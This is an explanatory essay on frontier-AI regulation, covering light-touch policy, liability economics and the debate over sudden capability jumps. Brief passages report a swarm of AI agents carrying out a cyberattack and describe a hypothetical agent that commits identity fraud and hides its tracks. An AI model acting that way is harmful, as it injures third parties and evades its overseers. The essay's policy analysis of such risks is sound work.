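# Capability jumps, dual-use risk and the case for binding AI safety rules

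## What light-touch regulation is and what its critics argue

Light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) lets developers release models without prior approval and relies on existing law, liability and voluntary measures to deal with any resulting harm. A company may put a new chatbot online the day it finishes training it, but if the company then uses the chatbot to mislead customers, the ordinary law of fraud and consumer protection applies. The United States federal government has held this position, at least officially, since 2025. Critics want binding safety rules that place legal duties on developers, backed by penalties or by a power to stop a release.

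Lawyers describe the disagreement as one between ex ante regulation and ex post enforcement. Ex ante regulation sets conditions to be met before starting an activity or selling a product, as when a US drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. Ex post enforcement consists of the lawsuits, fines and orders that follow a harm or a breach. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, describes a typical case of ex post enforcement. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database by scraping billions of images from platforms such as Facebook, people sued under state privacy laws, and the company settled for $50 million. By 2023, US police had already run nearly a million searches with the database.

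The dispute is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. One is Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. A capability jump is a large gain in a specific ability from one model, or one way of using a model, to the next. Curl and Rozenshtein give a harmless example, the sudden improvement in mathematics that came with OpenAI's o1 model. Mythos is a more worrying example. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model's hacking ability could disable software that power plants, banks and armed forces rely on, and adds that some people doubt the claim.

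An ability is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them or thieves break in, which is why Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of companies to patch important systems. Pre-deployment evaluation means checking a model for dangerous abilities and testing its safeguards before release. Anthropic voluntarily ran such an evaluation of Mythos in-house.

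### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's administration set out its position in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived online as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws when handing out AI-related funds, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations for theories of liability that burden innovation. It described the decision whether to publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and modify, as "fundamentally up to the developer".

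In the same document, the administration conceded much of the critics' case. It wrote that the most powerful systems may soon pose novel national security risks, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that poor understanding of how models work can make their behavior hard to predict. It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, but it did not require developers to take part. The administration was stricter on synthetic DNA. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration therefore accepts safety duties in advance of harm for laboratories, but it proposed none for models.

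The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) turned this outlook into recommendations for Congress. It recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and work through existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also recommends that Congress preempt (override by federal law) state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States would keep their general laws against fraud and for the protection of children and consumers, but they could not regulate AI development. For frontier models, it recommends that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand them and plan how to mitigate potential concerns. Kim and O'Brien (2026), in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, observed that the framework does not address the most catastrophic risks, such as out-of-control AI agents.

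Light-touch regulation relies on developers facing consequences after harm occurs, but the White House also asked that states not penalize them for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Catastrophic misuse by third parties is among the outcomes critics fear most. The recommendations do not include statutory wording, so it is unclear how much legal pressure on developers this clause would remove.

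In September 2026, President Trump rejected further AI guardrails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development, citing AI's growing role in building new AI and a July cyberattack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with his concerns. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that limits would help China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). It was his third such rejection in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

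Trump also argued that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports this alongside a stronger argument from David Sacks, a venture investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Sacks told the executives that they needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the companies "can self-police".

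By then, federal practice had moved away from the declared policy. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of unreleased models and, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department placed an export restriction on Mythos and a publicly available derivative, Fable 5, which cut off all access to both. It lifted the restriction on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and work with the government on future releases. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime", in which companies remain nominally free to release models but must satisfy standards that officials devise in secret. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, regards this as a loss. "Light touch"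 therefore describes the declared policy well but the practice only in part. In December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Trump was still encouraging "self-policing", after a voluntary accord with six company heads in September, while Democrats were preparing to take over Congress without an agreed bill.

### Who defends light touch, and on what ground

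Much of the general theory behind light-touch regulation comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that society thrives when innovators need no prior approval, and in R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom* he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach to policy. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives the working rule that experimentation should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted law should handle specific abuses. Anyone who accepts this rule but believes that a model like Mythos poses such a threat has a reason to want stricter regulation for that model, so much of the disagreement is about whether the threat is real.

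AEI's Daniel Lyons applied the theory to frontier models in May 2026, when some officials wanted the government to vet them as the FDA vets drugs. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), he argues that a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, whereas a language model meets a nearly infinite range of inputs, so certifying one as safe would give false security. He also argues that the cost of approval would protect established firms from newcomers. He prefers self-policing backed by litigation. Lawsuits over actual harms would show, case by case, which abilities and design choices cause injury, and industry standards would develop from there. He cites Mythos as evidence, since Anthropic found the danger and held the model back without a mandate.

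Lyons concludes too much from that example. It shows one safety-minded developer behaving well on one occasion, but rules are mainly for developers that would behave badly. His argument for learning case by case is more persuasive, but only for harms small enough that a society can recover from them and learn.

Other defenders stress that the government still acts under a light-touch approach. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites voluntary federal guidelines and the agreements under which most frontier companies let CAISI test models before launch. He also points to the internet, whose online markets and small businesses no regulator foresaw thirty years ago. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) endorses a description of the March framework as grounded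 in existing legal doctrine and focused on harms rather than speculative risks.

Industry support is harder to interpret. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable for the plan's approach to infrastructure, permits, exports and the removal of roadblocks. None of them gives a considered view on testing models before release, and by September 2026 the heads of two leading developers were asking for more oversight.

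### Positions between the ends

The Civitas Institute describes the debate before May 2026 as one between accelerationists, who want rapid deployment, and doomers, who want extensive testing first, though it admits that it is simplifying. Many authors stand somewhere in between, and the positions differ mainly in what they would require developers to do before release.

| Position | Before release | After a harm |
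|---|---|---|
| No regulation | No duty | No legal remedy against the developer |
| Light touch | No duty; testing is voluntary | Existing civil, consumer and criminal law |
| Transparency duties | The developer must disclose how it handles risk | Existing law, plus penalties for non-disclosure |
| Mandatory evaluation | The developer must test the model and fix what the tests reveal | Existing law, plus penalties for failing to test or fix |
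| Approval regulation | An authority must permit the release | Existing law, plus withdrawal of the permit |

Hardly anyone in this debate defends the first row. FAI headed its commentary on Mythos "No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch", and even libertarians, as Winter and Bullock summarize their position in *Radical Optionality*, would have government enforce existing laws and encourage self-regulation. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, would go further. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he notes that ordinary court-made liability already covers AI systems, unlike internet services, which are shielded by a federal statute, Section 230. He would keep that liability and add a transparency requirement for frontier developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would attach such duties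 to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes stricter regulation. It would make testing before release compulsory and give government the final authority over standards and penalties. This is much more than disclosure, though penalties for failing to test do not by themselves require a license for each model.

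### The critics' argument

Critics of light touch differ in detail, but their case can take the form of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Penalties after the fact neither deter nor repair catastrophic harm.
2. Dangerous abilities can arrive without warning.
3. Developers cannot separate these abilities from useful ones.
4. The abilities spread faster than law can act.
5. Therefore developers should have to test the most capable models before release, under an authority with the power to refuse it.

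Each premise rules out a less burdensome alternative. If the first is true, waiting for lawsuits is not enough, but a legislature could still list the dangerous kinds of model and ban them. The second premise rules that out, because nobody knows which models belong on the list until someone has tested them. A developer might then offer to delete the dangerous ability and release the rest of the model, but this is impossible if the third premise is true. If the fourth is true, the check must come before release, because a regulator cannot recall a model that strangers have already copied.

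The premises also claim less than they may seem to. The second requires only that dangerous abilities *can* appear without warning, since a modest chance of a very large harm may justify a precaution. But the conclusion depends on two unlisted assumptions, that tests can find the danger and that the power to refuse release prevents more damage than it causes. Lyons's objections about false security and protected incumbents challenge these assumptions, so someone could accept all four premises and still side with him.

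Much of this argument goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 listed authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note in the paper, not every author endorsed every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because the proposed duties begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. It excludes narrow systems built to design toxins, on the reasoning that their harms are foreseeable and more targeted law can deal with them.

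Anderljung and colleagues named three problems. The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, during development or afterwards. They wrote that overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but that specific abilities can improve quite suddenly, though they acknowledged that this second claim is contested. Users can also cause capability jumps after release by training a model further, writing better prompts, or connecting it to tools such as a search engine.

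The *deployment safety problem* is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Users find ways around safeguards, and whether a request is harmful may depend on context the developer never sees. For example, the same copywriting skill can be used to write a company's internal memo or a propaganda campaign. The paper cites a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which nearly every attempt to block bad uses also hinders good ones. The *proliferation problem* is that frontier models can spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft, because running a trained model costs far less than creating it.

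The three problems make one another worse. A developer may release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability, and with safeguards that were not designed for that ability. Criminals or hostile governments may have a copy before anyone notices. The paper also argued that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would miss part of the risk, because the dangerous user may not belong to any regulated sector.

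The numbered argument departs from the paper in two places. First, its opening premise is not among the paper's three problems. The paper does argue that self-regulation would probably not suffice and that proliferation makes accountability difficult, but the case against relying on penalties has to come from the theory of liability. Second, the paper's conclusion is milder than the argument's. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of ensuring compliance, with licensing as one option among several, and it warns against overregulation as well as delay.

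The 2023 paper's description of AI models is now out of date. Its examples are systems such as GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, and it puts the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. The paper states that the models then deployed did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Less than three years later, Anthropic was withholding a model because of what it could do to other people's software. The paper remains the usual starting point for the argument, but its premises now have to be judged on evidence from much more capable systems.

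## How liability after the fact deters harm, and when it fails

Companies expect to be sued if they injure people, so they take precautions before anyone gets hurt. These lawsuits mostly fall under tort law, which lets the victim of a wrongful injury recover the loss from whoever caused it. Penalties after the fact therefore work for most everyday harms, but the first premise of the critics' argument is that they neither deter nor repair catastrophic harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory of when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to deter harm, and his results support a narrower version of that premise.

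### How expected liability makes a firm take care

Suppose a firm can spend money on precautions, and each extra dollar reduces the chance of an accident by slightly less than the dollar before. Society bears both the cost of the precautions and the harm from any accident that still happens, so the efficient level of care minimizes the cost of precautions plus the harm from an accident multiplied by its probability.

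Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* how two liability rules can lead a firm to this level. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore bears the whole sum and chooses the efficient level of care. Under negligence, the firm pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If the court sets the standard at the efficient level, the firm will meet it, because that costs less than taking too little care and risking damages.

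Under strict liability, a court needs to measure only the harm, but under negligence it must also decide how much care was appropriate. For a frontier model, this might mean deciding how many weeks of testing were enough. In *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. He compares this to a road accident case, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been sufficient.

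A negligence rule also gives a firm too little reason to limit its activity, which for an AI developer means building and releasing models, because a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. Strict liability does not have this defect if the firm can pay the damages.

The need for liability depends on who the victims are. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so the market already gives the seller a reason to be careful. But if a criminal uses an AI model to help lock a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer. Weil argues that such third parties have no market leverage, and that without liability developers will spend too little on protecting them.

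### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether a society should rely on lawsuits or safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that existing practice was broadly sensible, because societies leave the typical tort mainly to liability and directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI does not clearly belong to either category.

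Liability often has the advantage on **knowledge**, because a developer knows how it trained its model, what its own tests found and what another safeguard would cost, whereas an agency has to learn this second-hand. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a regulator that cannot tell how much harm each firm might do and so sets one standard for all. The safer firms then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little, while a firm that faces liability can adjust its care to its own risk. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not, and firms that underestimate the danger take too little care. Governments may be in this position on biological weapons or foreign hackers, where much of the evidence is classified. Developers almost certainly know more than regulators about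 the ordinary failures of AI products, but it is much less clear who knows more about weapons-related abilities.

Liability works when the harm is small enough for the developer to pay for. A large developer can compensate a customer for a leaked file or a bad medical answer, but it may be unable to compensate a country for the loss of its power grid. The risk of harm too large for a developer to pay for is a reason for regulation.

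**The chance of escaping suit** also favors regulation, at least for misuse. Shavell notes that injurers may escape suit when harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread across many people. A thief who used a chatbot to write malicious code has no reason to reveal which one, and an AI-assisted fraud that costs a million people $20 each gives each victim little reason to sue. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of use, but Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that such monitoring is often infeasible for open-weight models (Ball, 2025).

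**Administrative cost** doesn't clearly favor either liability or regulation. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) starts from the fact that inspectors have to check firms whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts apply the negligence rule only after harm occurs. If harm is rare, liability therefore saves a lot of checking. But lawsuits are expensive. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. Inspection should also be fairly cheap because there are so few frontier firms.

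The case for regulation is strongest where an AI model could do very large harm that is hard to trace, because a firm's limited assets and its chance of escaping suit both reduce what it expects to pay. Shavell's model can be used to calculate how much less care the firm takes as a result.

### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it is liable for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 loss. This person will treat the accident like one that costs $30,000, since nobody can collect the rest.

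Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the loss if it happens, and y the firm's assets. Society wants the x that minimizes

x + p(x)L.

A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about its average cost, faces a different problem under strict liability if y is less than L. It minimizes

x + p(x)y.

For society, precautions are worth adding until another dollar spent on them prevents only a dollar of expected harm. A firm that expects to pay for only part of that harm stops earlier, when another dollar of precaution reduces its expected payments by only a dollar.

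An invented example shows the size of the effect. A disaster would cost $100 billion, so L = 100 with all amounts in billions of dollars. The chance of disaster is p(x) = 0.01 exp(−5x), which is 1% without any care and halves with every $139 million spent. Society's expected cost is then x + exp(−5x). It is lowest where 5 exp(−5x) = 1, so efficient care is ln(5)/5, or about 0.322. A firm with assets y between 20 and 100 spends only ln(y/20)/5, and a firm with 20 or less spends nothing.

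The chance of escaping liability has a similar effect. A solvent firm that expects to be held liable with probability q minimizes x + q p(x)L, so with q = 0.4 it behaves as if only $40 billion were at stake.

| Firm, under strict liability | Care ($ billion) | Chance of disaster | Care plus expected harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always held liable | 0.322 | 0.2% | 0.522 |
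| Assets of $50 billion, always held liable | 0.183 | 0.4% | 0.583 |
| Can pay in full, 40% chance of being held liable | 0.139 | 0.5% | 0.639 |
| Assets of $20 billion, always held liable | 0 | 1% | 1.000 |

In this example, halving the assets at stake doubles the chance of disaster, and even a firm with $20 billion takes no precautions. Limited assets and uncertain liability also compound each other. A firm with $50 billion in assets and a 40% chance of being held liable expects to lose only $20 billion from a disaster, so it too spends nothing on precautions.

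Limited assets also distort the decision to release the model. The firm with $20 billion expects to pay $200 million (1% of its assets), so it will release the model for any gain larger than that, even though the expected harm is $1 billion. The exact figures depend on the invented p(x), but more generally, care falls as assets fall and disappears when assets are low enough.

### How far the result applies to large developers

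Investors value the largest developers near or above a trillion dollars. On paper, such a company could pay for the $100 billion disaster ten times over, so the judgment-proof problem would not arise.

But equity is an estimate of future profits, and a disaster could destroy most of it. If a firm worth a trillion dollars lost 95% of its value after its model helped to cause an attack, only $50 billion would remain for the victims. The firm would still have more reason to take care than the $50 billion firm in the table, because its shareholders would lose $950 billion before any court ruled. A collapse in equity therefore reduces compensation more than it weakens deterrence, at least if investors connect the disaster with the firm. If nobody can tell whose model the attackers used, the share price may hardly move.

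Developers are less likely to be able to pay for the harm they cause if that harm is much larger, or if they are smaller firms with capable models. An engineered pandemic, for example, could cost many trillions and leave even the richest developer judgment-proof. Injurers can also shield assets from liability, as Shavell (2004) mentions in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. A company might do this by putting its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary.

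A better argument for existing law is that the problem is smaller under negligence, which Shavell describes as the dominant form of liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care owes no damages, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes payment less likely. Suppose the court in the example sets the standard at the efficient $322 million. If the firm with $50 billion spent only $183 million, it would face expected damages of $200 million, for a total of $383 million, so meeting the standard is cheaper. The same holds for any firm with more than about $37 billion in assets, if it is sure to be held liable, and for the solvent firm with a 40% chance of being caught. Only the firm with $20 billion still takes no care.

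This removes much of the problem, but it assumes that the court knows the right standard. If courts ask only whether a developer followed established practice, as Weil expects, they may set the standard well below $322 million, because the field's practices are only a few years old. The firm would then do only enough to meet that lower standard.

### Criminal users and losses that money cannot repair

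A victim must also show that the developer caused the loss. Shavell gives the example of a surgeon who operates negligently but is not liable because the patient would have died anyway. When a criminal uses an AI model, the equivalent question is whether the crime would have succeeded without it. The answer depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. If the attacker could have got the same help from a rival's model or a textbook, the developer has a good defense.

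Even a developer that made a real contribution to the harm may not be liable, because courts also require the connection to be reasonably close. Another person's deliberate crime can break that connection unless the developer should have foreseen it. Foreseeability works tolerably well for a product with a few obvious misuses. But Ball argues that it has no natural limit when the product is intelligence, since intelligence is involved in everything people do. He imagines pre-rational humans who buy water from a spring that gives them full human intelligence, and asks whether the spring's owner should be liable for everything anyone does with that intelligence afterwards. Courts could make developers liable for far too much by treating all misuse as foreseeable, or for no deliberate misuse at all by holding only the criminal responsible.

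Liability also deters less well when nobody can tell which firm caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss exceeds 50%. Suppose an attacker used one of five similar models and nobody can find out which. Each developer has a 20% chance of being responsible, so none pays, and liability gives a developer that foresees this no reason to take care. Shavell describes proportional liability, an alternative that courts have sometimes adopted, under which each firm would pay a fifth of the damages. In theory this restores the right incentive, but only if the court can estimate each firm's true share of the risk. If it used market shares instead, the developer with the best safeguards would pay as much per customer as the one with the worst.

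Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that would close one gap. He describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, after which the agent steals identities through fraudulent emails and hides its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the conduct would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. This deals sensibly with an agent that goes wrong by itself. But the bill does not cover cases where the user intended the crime, which is the misuse that critics of light-touch regulation mostly have in mind.

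Money cannot replace some losses, such as deaths. Shavell explains that a firm will take too little care unless its expected payment reflects these losses, but courts find them hard to value. Damages for death tend to follow the victim's lost earnings, so they are low for children and the elderly. Shavell suggests adding fines paid to the state, which would raise the firm's payment without changing what victims receive. Fines could improve deterrence for a firm that can afford them, but a disaster with enough deaths would exhaust the firm's assets even without a fine.

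### The case for relying on liability

In *The Case for AI Liability*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, Weil opposes a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. His main argument is that liability doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI is. Experts differ enormously on that question, and a legislature or licensing agency has to settle on an answer before it can write a rule. Liability assigns responsibility once someone has suffered a real injury, and the amount owed grows with the harm. He adds that detailed safety rules give a firm little reason to do more than they require, while the fear of lawsuits gives it reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

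Like Lyons's argument for learning case by case, this is persuasive for harms that recur. For a rare catastrophe, the disagreement remains, because the firm has to act on its own estimate of the risk. In the worked example, a solvent company that believed the danger was a fifth of its true size would spend nothing on care, and no earlier court judgment would have corrected its estimate. Weil also wants strict liability for developers in some cases, which goes beyond existing law. His argument therefore supports the general preference for lawsuits over licenses, but not the White House's request that states refrain from penalizing developers for what third parties do with their models.

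#### Compulsory insurance

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to insure, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. A legislature could require them to insure. In the example, full insurance would cost $200 million if the firm took efficient care, which a firm with $20 billion can easily afford. If the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and sets the premium accordingly, the firm bears the full expected harm and chooses the efficient $322 million of care.

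If the insurer cannot observe care, requiring insurance makes the firm less careful. Shavell shows that a fully insured firm takes no care if its premium does not depend on its behavior. An AI insurer would therefore have to understand the developer's models and safeguards about as well as a competent regulator. It would also need enough capital to pay $100 billion and a way to price an event that has never happened. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Lower coverage would be easier to sell, but it would leave the largest losses uninsured.

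Shavell considers requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets before they can take part in the activity. This requirement does not depend on insurers' knowledge, and it keeps out the firms that would take the least care. It also keeps out some firms whose work would do more good than harm, and in AI it would favor the largest companies.

#### Punitive damages

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, and the economic reason to do so is that some injurers escape liability. Shavell shows that if a firm pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, multiplying damages by 1/q makes its expected payment equal to the expected harm. The firm with a 40% chance of being held liable would have to pay 2.5 times the loss, or $250 billion. A firm with a trillion dollars might be able to pay this, but for many others the larger bill would only worsen the judgment-proof problem.

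In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller harms that a developer can pay for but that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose there are 20 near misses for every $100 billion disaster, and more care makes both rarer in the same proportion. A firm with $20 billion could then pay $4 billion for each near miss. Its expected payments, including the $20 billion it would lose in the disaster itself, would equal the expected harm, so it would take efficient care.

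The figure of 20 would be hard to set, because a judge or jury would have to estimate how close an incident came to a catastrophe. This brings back the disagreement about risk that liability was supposed to avoid. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal incidents. The proposal also depends on near misses happening first. If a dangerous ability can appear suddenly and the first serious misuse of it is the catastrophe, there will be no earlier incident to award damages for.

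#### Ball's exchange of liability for certification

Ball is much more critical of tort law, at least for misuse of frontier models. He compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because people can misuse such a basic technology in too many ways for any provider to answer for them all. He also objects that plaintiffs sue the richest defendant rather than the most culpable one. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest company to sue. He also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases happened to arrive.

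Under his alternative, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards for developers and audit them every year. Joining would be voluntary, and in exchange a certified developer would be immune from tort suits over misuse by its customers. It would lose this immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier withdrew approval. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would then lose immunity. Developers would remain liable for their own use of models, including when a model escaped a secure environment during internal use and harmed outsiders.

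The analogy with utilities offers limited support. Ball notes that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so their protection from lawsuits came with public oversight. His proposal likewise replaces one form of control with another, and it shows that someone who distrusts both courts and a central regulator can still want standards that apply before harm occurs. Whether it would improve safety depends heavily on the certifiers. A developer that expects little liability for misuse has little to gain from joining, so the exchange is least attractive where the law is weakest. Developers that do join lose much of their financial reason to exceed the standard.

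Ball would also accept a version in which immunity ends above some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Firms would then still be liable for the largest harms, where a mistake by the certifier would matter most. But these are also the harms a firm is least likely to be able to pay for.

### Liability and regulation as complements

The theory allows regulation and liability to be used together. Shavell also studied firms that must both meet a regulatory minimum and pay for any harm they cause if held liable. If limited assets or the chance of escaping suit weaken liability only moderately, using both is better than using either alone. The minimum can then be lower than it would be without lawsuits, because the firms that create the most risk will exceed it for fear of liability. But if liability is very weak, no firm exceeds the minimum, and the regulator has to set it as if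 lawsuits did not exist.

For frontier AI, this suggests that lawsuits can provide most of the deterrence against defective products, bad advice and ordinary fraud, where developers can pay and victims can often identify them. For a mass-casualty attack, a minimum standard would have to provide most of the protection. But a firm that merely follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may still release too many risky models. Shavell makes this point about safety regulation in general, and it is a reason to keep liability even where it deters only weakly.

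Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), but they started from uncertainty about what courts will demand. A firm that cannot predict the standard of care may take too little care, hoping for a lenient court, or too much, to be safe. A regulatory minimum corrects the first error, and they found that it should be lower than the standard a regulator would choose if there were no liability. Developers of frontier models face much of this uncertainty because courts have rarely had to decide what reasonable care means in training or releasing such a model.

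## Whether dangerous abilities arrive without warning

Courts and regulators can learn from small accidents only if small accidents come before large ones. The critics' second premise is that AI may not follow this order, because one version of a model may be harmless and the next may be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether language models improve in such jumps, and much of the disagreement is about how to score the models.

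### How smooth learning can produce a sudden ability

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Its training loss measures how badly it predicts, and falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Loss changes predictably with the scale of training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves relating the two across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, plot their losses against scale and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

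However, the developer cannot tell from the loss alone what the larger model will be able to do. Many tasks consist of a series of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for 32 steps, the length of a simulated network attack in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models.

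| Reliability per step | Average failures if all 32 steps are tried | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| 97% | 1.0 | 37.7% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 72.5% |

When reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of finishing the attack rises from about 3% to more than 70%. A tester who counted failed steps would see steady improvement, while one who recorded only finished attacks would see an ability appear almost without warning. Small samples sharpen this contrast, because a model that finishes 3.4% of the time has about a 70% chance of failing all of ten attempts, so it would probably score zero.

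The steps in a real task are not independent. A model that lacks one necessary technique will fail at the same place every time, however reliable it is elsewhere. Once it learns that technique, its completion rate could go from zero to 70% from one version to the next, and that jump would be real.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On an arithmetic benchmark that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computing power, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same, but only at 68 billion.

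Another of their examples shows how easily people can misread a failure. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture was the cause. Google's much larger PaLM model later did better than chance without any major change in architecture.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers had mostly created sudden jumps in ability by their choice of metric. In their simple mathematical model, a language model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly. But if a researcher gives credit only when all n tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly that probability to the power n,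 which stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives a smooth curve.

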